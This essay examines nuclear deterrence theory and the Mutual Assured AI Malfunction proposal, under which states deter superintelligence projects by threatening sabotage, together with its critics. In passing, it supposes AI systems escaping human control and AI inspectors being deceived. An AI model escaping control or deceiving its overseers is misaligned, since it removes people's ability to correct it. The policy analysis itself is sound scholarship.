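# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its reliance on stable nuclear deterrence

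## What makes nuclear deterrence stable, and what would break it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states restrain one another's bids for AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The scheme is modelled on nuclear deterrence and may also depend on it. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overturn the nuclear balance. That balance may be what keeps an act of sabotage from escalating into a general war.

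A state deters an attack by persuading a rival that attacking would leave it worse off. Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on the threat of retaliation. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built an arsenal able to devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike, a condition that strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD). Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, gave the official American version in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, defining assured destruction as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". This ability is called second-strike capability. The threat to it is a disarming strike, a first strike that destroys or disables enough of the enemy's weapons to prevent serious retaliation.

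The political scientist Robert Jervis summarized the common view that neither side could protect itself in an all-out war, so neither could win one. He thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed this effect, since the more closely one studies it, the more it looks like a compromise rather than an American victory.

### Why a surviving arsenal removes the gain from striking first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling worked through the reasoning with a small game. Two countries each choose to attack or wait. In the table, the first number in each cell is what country A gets and the second is what country B gets.

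| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, because peace is worth 1 and a surprise attack only 0.5. If A is sure that B will attack, A should also attack, because attacking yields 0 and waiting yields −0.5. Peace therefore depends on each country's confidence that the other will wait, and Schelling asked how much doubt would break it. He assumed that each country had some chance of attacking even when it should wait, through madness, miscalculation or accident. If *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, waiting remains the better choice only while the chance of an enemy attack is below 1 − *h*.

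When *h* is 0.5, the limit is also 0.5. If each country has a 0.2 chance of attacking when it should not, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace.

Second-strike capability works by lowering *h*, because a surprise attack gains very little when the victim can still hit back. When *h* is 0.1, peace holds as long as suspicion stays below 90 per cent, but when *h* is 0.9, suspicion slightly above 10 per cent is enough to start the war. If a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, so that *h* exceeds 1, both countries attack even without fear. If striking first neither wins anything nor reduces the damage the attacker suffers, even strong fear gives no reason to strike.

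Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) starts with the idea that two countries' fears can reinforce each other: A may attack because A fears that B fears that A will attack. In his simple game, this does not happen. Either one country has enough reason to attack on the basic odds alone, or neither attacks. But the fears do reinforce each other once he adds imperfect warning systems. A country that fears attack sets its alarms to go off on weaker evidence, which catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms. Its rival sees a greater chance of a mistaken launch and makes its own alarms more sensitive. Invulnerable weapons ease this problem too, because a government that can still retaliate after an attack has less need to act on an ambiguous radar signal.

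Schelling argued that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Equal arsenals do not guarantee safety. He gave the example of two evenly matched gunfighters in the Old West, each of whom wanted to draw first because either could kill the other.

### How an arsenal survives

Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that two nuclear powers do not deter each other automatically, because owning bombs does not guarantee the ability to retaliate. He wrote that a retaliatory force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. A journalist had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be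 enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even a dispersed and heavily sheltered bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack on that scale.

Nuclear states usually protect their weapons from a disarming strike by spreading them over several kinds of launcher, each hard to destroy for a different reason. Submarines are hard to find because, as *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) points out, they are small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean, and physics limits how far a usable trace of engine noise can travel through churning water. Mobile launchers on land can move after the enemy has located them. Bombers on alert can take off before the missiles arrive. Missiles in silos cannot move, but the silos are deep and made of concrete, so an attacker needs a near-direct hit to destroy them.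 An enemy planning a disarming strike has to overcome all of these defenses within minutes of one another.

By 1967, according to McNamara, the United States had 1,000 missile launchers in underground silos and 656 more on 41 submarines, most of which were at sea. It also had about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40 per cent of them on high alert. The alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons. He estimated that 400 of these would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, so the United States could lose four-fifths of its alert weapons and still inflict that damage.

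Schelling concluded from this logic that Americans should welcome missile submarines on both sides, and should even hope that the problem of detecting them had no solution, because a rival who fears losing his weapons has a reason to use them early. He also showed that larger arsenals can be more stable than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each incoming missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of its own. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire slightly more than 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling called this example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show why a modest lead in numbers gives an attacker little advantage against a large and protected force.

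Nuclear superiority short of a disarming capability is of doubtful value because the other side can still retaliate. Some theorists still argue that the United States should seek superiority to compel its rivals, but Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject this argument in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, terms that the political scientist Glenn Snyder used in the title of a 1959 monograph. Denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a strong lock discourages a burglar. Punishment discourages it by threatening harm in return, as the prospect of prison does. MAD is deterrence by punishment, since neither country can stop the other's missiles from landing. But it also depends on denial, because the threat to retaliate is believable only if silos and hidden submarines prevent the enemy from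 carrying out a successful disarming strike.

### The two ways to break the balance

A country could escape retaliation by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch or by stopping them in flight. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), says that a state using AI to escape retaliation would need a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. He doubts that AI could provide either, while Hendrycks and colleagues think that it might. A disarming strike would make two of Wohlstetter's hurdles harder for the enemy to clear, surviving the attack and ordering retaliation, while a defence would make it harder for the enemy's weapons to reach their targets.

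Missile defences can make deterrence less stable, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack may still be able to stop a weakened retaliation. For example, a country with 1,000 warheads might face an enemy with 100 interceptors that never miss. If the country attacks at full strength, 900 warheads get through. If the enemy strikes first and leaves it only 120, its retaliation delivers 20. The interceptors stop a tenth of the full attack but five-sixths of the retaliation, so they help the enemy most if it strikes first. A first strike and missile defences therefore combine to limit retaliation, and neither has to be perfect if the other is good.

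McNamara also objected that missile defence would feed the arms race. According to a Department of State history, he told supporters of Nike-X, a proposed American missile defence, that the Soviet Union would add just enough missiles to overwhelm it, and that the United States would spend many billions of dollars for no real gain in protection. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in his September 1967 speech. University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* records that the same speech announced an American missile defence, but his objection was to a heavy one. That June, he had explained the danger of missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

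Five years later Moscow had changed its position. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972), the two governments agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. Each could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at either site, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one. The preamble says that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war, which matches McNamara's concerns. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, explains that the treaty left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through the other's defences.

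The permission to defend silos fits the same reasoning. Schelling had observed that a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from one large bomb was discouraging, whereas a defence that preserved a large part of the striking force could guarantee retaliation severe enough to deter an attack. The negotiators also considered technology that did not yet exist. In its letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) noted an agreement to discuss specific limits on any future defence based on "other physical principles".

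The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The United States and Russia remained vulnerable to each other, and in 2025 Goldstein and Salib still counted both as able to inflict global destruction. The treaty's ban on nationwide missile defences seems to have mattered less than the difficulty of building a defence that works against a large arsenal, and that difficulty is now the only obstacle to one.

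### Imminent attacks and growing threats

A government may strike first to preempt an attack it believes is imminent, or it may launch a preventive attack because a rival is growing stronger and war now looks better than war or submission later. Second-strike capability does not address these two motives equally well. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* treats their underlying causes in separate chapters, one on the advantages of moving first and one on the "windows" that open and close as power shifts.

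Secure arsenals on both sides remove most of the case for preemption, because striking first gains so little. They also make preventive war suicidal against a country that already has such an arsenal, but a country still building one lacks that protection. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two examples from that period. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the examples show only that preventive war was tempting.

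A country with a secure arsenal may also be tempted to attack first if it expects that arsenal to become vulnerable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government may attack while it still can if it believes its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

### What stability at the top leaves open below

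Most hostile acts fall far short of nuclear war. Strategists rank the actions a state may take in a conflict by severity on an escalation ladder, with harassment or spying near the bottom and all-out nuclear war at the top. Schelling thought the main danger was a general war that neither government had chosen, rather than leaders' deliberate decisions to climb from one rung to the next. A limited war, he wrote, "can get out of hand by degrees", and each step makes general war more likely. He compared the steps to a row of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off such a war.

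On this view, the risk itself deters. A state can credibly threaten a one-in-twenty chance of annihilation over a small matter, though nobody would believe a threat to make it certain. If the threat fails, both sides still have nineteen-to-one odds of avoiding annihilation. Schelling had in mind hostile acts too small to trigger massive retaliation and unsuited to a limited war, such as jamming early-warning radar and the "instigation of sabotage in NATO countries".

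Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) traces the old dispute over whether nuclear weapons discourage such acts. The paradox is that safety from all-out war can make smaller attacks more tempting, because each side trusts the other not to answer them with nuclear weapons. Snyder suggested in 1961 that the Soviets probably saw a range of "minor ventures" that they could undertake with impunity. By 1965, he reported that the literature commonly made the point that a more stable nuclear balance means less stability at lower levels of violence, and Jervis stated the idea in general form in 1984. Goldstein and Salib offer the recent example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which American nuclear weapons did not prevent because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible.

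Snyder added in 1965 that "one could argue precisely the opposite", a caveat later writers tend to leave out. Schelling's trip wires show how that argument would go, since if a small fight can slide into a nuclear war, fear of the nuclear war should discourage the small fight. The disagreement is about how far leaders trust themselves and each other to stop in time.

India and Pakistan are the closest thing to a test of the paradox. After both made their nuclear capabilities public, they went through the Kargil War of 1999, a crisis in 2001–02 that followed an attack on the Indian parliament, and the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Optimists about deterrence stress that none of these became a full-scale war, while Krepon stresses that they happened at all. The paradox predicts both, but there are too few cases to show how the two countries would have behaved without nuclear weapons. Krepon also noticed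 that the worst crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, came in roughly the first fifteen years of their nuclear competition, when each side could monitor the other only crudely and the two had not yet settled the tacit rules about what each would tolerate.

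## How is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction supposed to work?

The worst Soviet–American crises came before the two governments had learned what each would tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to settle such rules for AI before a crisis does it for them. Their paper came out in March 2025, and they revised it that April. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and the argument for it has five steps:

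1. A state that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it or keep control of it.
2. If the state loses control, the AI endangers every country. If the state keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival.
3. Rivals can sabotage an AI project fairly easily, and its builder can do little to protect it.
4. Rivals who see the danger will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds.
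5. A government that expects this will not try to gain dominance through AI.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, presents the first two steps as a dilemma in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A rival government has reason to fear the project even without knowing how it will turn out or accepting researchers' warnings about losing control of AI. If the government thinks control is easy, it has all the more reason to fear domination. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, say that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

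Deterring a project is harder than sabotaging it. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and the project costs 10. It will give up the attempt only if it expects sabotage to succeed more than nine times in ten. The more it values dominance relative to the project's cost, the more reliable sabotage must be. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, also object that a state loses much the same thing by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead.

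Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a government that will not give up. Such a government has to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project, and it reveals its intentions to its rivals by refusing to negotiate. This is a good argument that sabotage would slow a determined state down, but weaker support for the claim that the state would not try. Hendrycks and Khoja do also doubt that any government would press on at all costs against the response they describe.

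### Intelligence recursion

Premise 2 holds only if a lead in AI can grow into dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could do so through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs its successors. People would no longer set the pace, as they do when AI only assists them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Running 10,000 copies of it would provide the labour of a million researchers, without stopping to sleep. Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200 in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja 2025), so the copies would do 5,000 times as much work. The argument requires only a tenfold increase in the speed of progress, enough to fit a decade of AI development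 into a year. The difference leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for running experiments.

A recursion could make a short lead matter much more. The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two countries' AI capabilities were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a country that automated its research first could leave the other far behind. If automation made research ten times faster, a country that started six months early would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival began.

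The same speed makes it harder to keep control, because people cannot check each generation of AIs before it designs the next. Since a recursion could lead to either domination or loss of control, Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as a red line, a point at which rivals would be justified in disrupting the project. A red line helps only if rivals can see a state crossing it and have time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines if the time proved too short.

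Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the scheme works best when AI progress is neither too fast nor too slow. China may not notice an American breakthrough in time if progress is too fast, and has no need to attack if progress is slow enough for it to keep up. He thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China enough warning, but he calls the red line fuzzy because a country could automate its research gradually and never take one step large enough to provoke an attack.

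### What superintelligence might do to nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. The lesser is subnuclear dominance, a large advantage that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. For example, a country with far better drones and cyberweapons might win any conventional war, but the loser could still destroy the winner's cities with nuclear weapons. The greater is a strategic monopoly, in which one state overturns the nuclear balance and can impose its will on its rivals.

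AI could undermine nuclear retaliation by helping an attacker destroy weapons before they are launched or intercept them afterwards. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI might expose missile submarines by making the oceans more transparent, and might reveal the positions of mobile launchers. Either would make a disarming strike easier. He also suggested that a superintelligence could design a good missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja also list missile defence among possible "superweapons", along with next-generation drones and highly destructive cyberweapons.

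None of this shows that any of these weapons would work, and Hendrycks accepts that undermining MAD would be difficult. His case rests on how many chances a superintelligence would have to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that how fast a state could develop new weapons matters more than any particular weapon. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks argued that anyone who expects the nuclear balance to survive is betting that extra intelligence would bring no destabilizing breakthroughs. He did not think other governments would accept that bet. The argument could hold even if a strategic monopoly were impossible, as long as governments feared one enough to act. The danger from a superintelligence that nobody controls does not depend on these weapons.

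Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "does not displace MAD" but describes an additional vulnerability that the superpowers share. Each could destroy the other's cities and also disable the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect nuclear deterrence to keep working while states threaten sabotage. One purpose of the sabotage is to stop anyone from ending that deterrence.

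### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible interventions on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to learn what rival states are building and how far along they are. States already spy on one another's technology, so this rung requires little that is new.

The next option is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a project so that it runs late or produces a disappointing AI. The developers may never learn why, since ambitious projects also fail for ordinary reasons. Secrecy lowers the risk of a violent response, but it also makes the sabotage less effective as a warning, because a government that blames its own engineers doesn't learn that its rivals are willing to act.

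An overt cyberattack visibly disrupts a data centre or the services it relies on, so it both delays the project and shows that a rival objects. Hendrycks and Khoja count early escalation as a form of communication, because a limited attack can establish what a state will tolerate when talks have failed to do so.

A further escalation would be kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks on data centres with missiles or other weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary, but say that some leaders may consider them if lesser measures fail, on the grounds that domination or catastrophe would be worse. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the strikes would be "pretty needless", because cyberattacks could do the job.

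The top rung is broader hostilities. A state might threaten things unrelated to AI, or move on to the existing escalation ladders between the great powers, which end in nuclear war. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions rises through conventional missile strikes to nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, though he thinks each harsher step is much less likely than the one before.

Hendrycks and colleagues call covert or overt attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks." Their hopes for stability rest mostly on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. If a state can reliably stop a project with a cyberattack, it can make a credible threat at little risk. If cyberattacks cause only short delays, the state has to choose between letting the project continue and escalating to attacks that kill people.

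### Why data centres are hard to protect

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government seeking a strategic monopoly would be unable to put its project beyond the reach of attack. Above-ground data centres cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also make it harder to remove the large amount of heat that a very large computer produces.

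A bunker would also leave a project vulnerable through the people and software inside it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that American AI companies were "basically an open book" to China. By his account, Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading companies, and Beijing could put pressure on them through their families. He did not recommend dismissing them, because he thought that would wreck American competitiveness. He also thought the companies would lose much of their workforce if they had to require security clearances and move everyone to a guarded site. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for the best AI chips is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years.

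Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that rivals could attack an underground data centre while it was being built. This is probably their strongest argument, since it applies however well protected the finished bunker would be. But rivals would have to act on the evidence of a construction site, years before they could know what the computers inside would do. They would also feel the pressure towards preventive war that arises whenever a chance to attack is about to disappear.

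All these arguments concern AI projects that need enormous, concentrated computing power. If developers could spread the work over many smaller sites, or do it with far fewer chips, an attacker would have more targets to find and be less sure of having stopped the project. Delaney lists distributed training as one way the United States might keep going despite attacks, although he too describes computing power as very centralized for now.

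### Keeping sabotage from spreading

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to remain stable on its own, so they recommend several measures, most of which have a Cold War precedent.

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on an escalation ladder | One side mistaking sabotage for the start of a war | Mapping the steps that lead to a launch |
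| Build data centres far from cities | Harm to civilians | Keeping missile silos away from cities |
| Do not harden data centres | Fear that a rival will soon be beyond reach | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Allow inspections | Attacks on harmless projects | The Open Skies Treaty |
| Use AI to verify compliance | Inspectors learning commercial or military secrets | None |

Building data centres far from cities matters even for cyberattacks. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that if a power plant serves both a data centre and a city, disabling it would hurt the whole population and invite a harsher response. He compared building data centres remotely to "city avoidance", the later Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities.

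The rule against hardening data centres reverses part of the nuclear practice it imitates. Under MAD, both sides protected their missiles but left their cities exposed. Under MAIM, a data centre that might produce a strategic monopoly has to stay exposed, as the cities did, because protecting it brings the monopoly closer. This rule is hard for governments to accept, since the same computers may be valuable to their economies and armed forces, and some critics think hardening would make the world safer.

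Inspections would help states tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. If rivals could see that a data centre only ran consumer services, they would have no reason to attack it. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, rested on a similar idea. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could eventually examine code on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak what the code contained. They call this speculative, and each side would have to trust an inspector that the other could try to deceive.

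The measures apply only to states with something to lose. Because terrorists and reckless regimes may not respond to threats, Hendrycks and colleagues pair deterrence with nonproliferation, chiefly by tracking AI chips and protecting the files that contain advanced models. A third part of their strategy, competitiveness, covers chip supply and the adoption of AI in the economy and the armed forces. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the great powers would keep competing over robotics, chips and drones. He thought an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would give them a reason to cooperate against terrorists, but one that could find submarines would lead them to consider sabotaging each other.

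The standoff is supposed to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja write of holding off superintelligence for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. In their paper's conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

### The strategies it was meant to replace

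Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal with three others. The first is to impose no restraint. Governments would not require companies to test AI for dangerous abilities, and companies could sell chips and release models to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this because adversaries and terrorists could get the chips and models too.

The second is a voluntary moratorium, under which developers would stop either immediately or when their systems showed dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking. They object that armed forces want those same abilities. Without verification, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret, and nobody could enforce the agreement without a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja later argued that sabotage could lead to such agreements, because it would give states a reason to accept inspections and a way to punish violations.

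The third is a monopoly, and the version that most concerned them was an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a programme in 2024. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb largely in secret. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that secrecy would now be impossible, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. China would see the project coming and, on the argument above, sabotage it. He also thought the American lead had shrunk too far for the United States to count on winning a race.

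This last objection applies to both opponents and supporters of the moratorium. If neither country can be sure of winning, each has more to gain from stopping the other but less reason to believe the other is about to dominate it.

### Description or advice

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their abstract that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but elsewhere they put it in the future. In an opinion piece for Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expected it to become the default as governments recognized the danger. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China had noticed the idea yet.

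These statements are compatible if the first refers to vulnerability and the others to deterrence. AI projects in 2025 were already vulnerable to sabotage. But a government cannot be deterred by a threat that neither it nor its rivals have thought of, so deterrence, the last step of the argument, had not yet occurred.

The proposal also recommends policies. In Time, its proponents urged the United States to make clear that any rival project aimed at superintelligence would "provoke retaliation", and to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja later said that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The Center for AI Safety wrote on its advocacy site that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

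Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation and finds that the original paper defends both. The prediction, "descriptive MAIM", is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop a country from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation, "normative MAIM", is that people should try to bring this about because it would be the safest likely path. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

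Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of sabotage whether or not anyone adopts their proposals, so agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make an existing danger more manageable. This defence works well for inspections and for building datacenters in remote places, but less well for the advice to expand cyberattack capabilities, which would make sabotage easier and might make it more likely.

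Whether the recommendation is good depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. Choosing among them requires estimating how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without more time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

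For the prediction, he offers rough probabilities, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. Given both, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they account for how a nuclear-armed government would respond after a rival had sabotaged its project, which the five-step argument leaves out.

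## Does the threat of sabotage need nuclear retaliation behind it?

Delaney estimates that the United States would probably back down after Chinese sabotage because it fears a world war, and nuclear weapons are the main reason to fear one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Both could be right, because sabotage could stop an AI project without any nuclear threat, while fear of nuclear war might still keep the sabotaged country from escalating.

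### Three jobs for nuclear weapons

One role of the nuclear threat is to protect the saboteur from reprisal. Suppose China disables an American data centre. The United States might want to bomb the units responsible, to punish them and prevent a second attack, but bombing China could lead to a Chinese nuclear strike on American cities. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention this protection when they explain how sabotage deters, so readers have to infer it from their remark that MAIM leaves MAD in place.

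Nuclear deterrence can also limit the fighting once it has begun. If the two governments start trading cyberattacks or missile strikes, fear of nuclear war gives each a reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to saying this, since they want states to agree on an escalation ladder so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. But they do not say that nuclear weapons would keep the exchange small.

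In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depended on size, strength and skill. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Nuclear weapons therefore set only a loose limit on the fighting. Fearon warns that nuclear war becomes more likely the more both sides care about the stakes, and under MAIM each side may believe that its survival is at stake.

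Nuclear weapons also back the top rung of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens things other than its rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues are almost explicit about this, since they describe the rung as leading to the great powers' nuclear escalation ladders, but they do not recommend threatening a nuclear strike to stop an AI project. A saboteur needs these larger threats only if sabotage fails, but it needs protection from retaliation as soon as it carries out an attack the victim can trace.

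### Seven conditions for MAD

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that they think make MAD effective and check whether MAIM meets each one. They compare a threatening advance in AI to a nuclear launch, and a maiming attack to the retaliation. They find four of the conditions missing and the other three uncertain.

| Condition | Why nuclear weapons meet it | What they find for MAIM |
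|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | Nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for anything else | Missing: AI improves gradually |
| Visible attack | The victim can see missiles coming | Missing: developers may hide projects, and rivals may misjudge an AI's abilities |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows who fired | Missing: an AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Retaliatory force survives | A first strike leaves enough weapons to reply | Unclear: nobody knows what an AI-assisted attack could disable |
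| Retaliation succeeds | The enemy cannot intercept it | Unclear: developers could rebuild or train models elsewhere |
| Weapons stay under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | Unclear: an AI might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Missing: governments do not yet think in these terms |

The case against MAIM is weaker on attribution than on the other missing conditions. Wildeford and Delaney have in mind the hostile use of a finished AI, such as a swarm of autonomous weapons with no obvious operator. MAIM is supposed to work earlier, while the AI is still in development, and a large data centre has a fixed location. But the location does not always show who is responsible. Kreps and colleagues point out that a country may operate a data centre on another country's territory, so an attack on it would involve a third government.

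The lack of a red line is a more serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney mention in a footnote that for countries not officially recognized as nuclear powers, the red line is building nuclear weapons at all. This is closer to MAIM than a missile launch is, since both concern a weapon that does not yet exist. But they think outsiders can recognize a nuclear weapons programme much more easily than some forms of dangerous AI research. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article accepted several of their points as reasons that MAD is "a much more stable mutual vulnerability" than MAIM, but thought they had overstated the difficulties.

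### Preemption instead of retaliation

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that such comparisons apply the wrong standard. They wrote that MAD works through retaliation, whereas MAIM works through preemption, in which a state disrupts a rival's project because it sees an imminent threat. They compared this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They called the parallel with MAD "pedagogical", meaning that it helps to explain MAIM but is not a premise of the argument.

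On this account, MAIM requires no retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say it requires no attribution either, because a government may abandon a project that somebody will probably sabotage, even if it would never learn who. They add that MAD has lasted even though reality has strained its assumptions too, so a scheme does not have to meet every theoretical condition.

The emphasis on preemption was not new. In Time, the proposal's authors had already written of "preemptive sabotage".

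The reply answers part of Wildeford and Delaney's comparison. If MAIM requires no retaliation, it doesn't need a force that can retaliate after a first strike. But a saboteur still has to notice the project in time, and the attack still has to work. Both matter more under preemption, because a state that acts too late or fails has nothing to fall back on unless it is willing to punish its rival in some other way.

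Much of what Hendrycks and Khoja call preemption is closer to prevention, since an unfinished AI is usually a growing danger rather than an imminent attack. The proposal's abstract uses the term "preventive sabotage". Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as governments grasp the danger, they will come to regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. This would restrain a sabotaged state from retaliating only if that state agreed that its own project had been an act of war.

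### Why the victim might not hit back

Preemption is a form of deterrence by denial. It may be enough to stop a project, but it gives the government that loses the project no reason to refrain from retaliating. A maiming attack damages computers, software or power supplies, but the victim still has its missiles, bombers and hackers.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The Iranian case does not help show whether the threat of sabotage needs nuclear retaliation behind it, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the other two cases have a similar weakness.

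Germany was already at war with the states sabotaging its weapons programme, so they had little escalation to fear. These cases are good evidence that states will sabotage dangerous weapons programmes, but not that one nuclear power could sabotage another's without starting a war.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) drew the same distinction between MAD and MAIM a month before Hendrycks and Khoja did, but gave escalation a larger role. Arnold describes the risk of uncontrollable escalation as helping to sustain MAIM. A government that suspects a rival of nearing a breakthrough must weigh the harm from retaliation against the harm of living under the rival's dominance. So even if the saboteur is not threatening to retaliate, its decision to carry out its threat still depends on how it expects the victim to retaliate.

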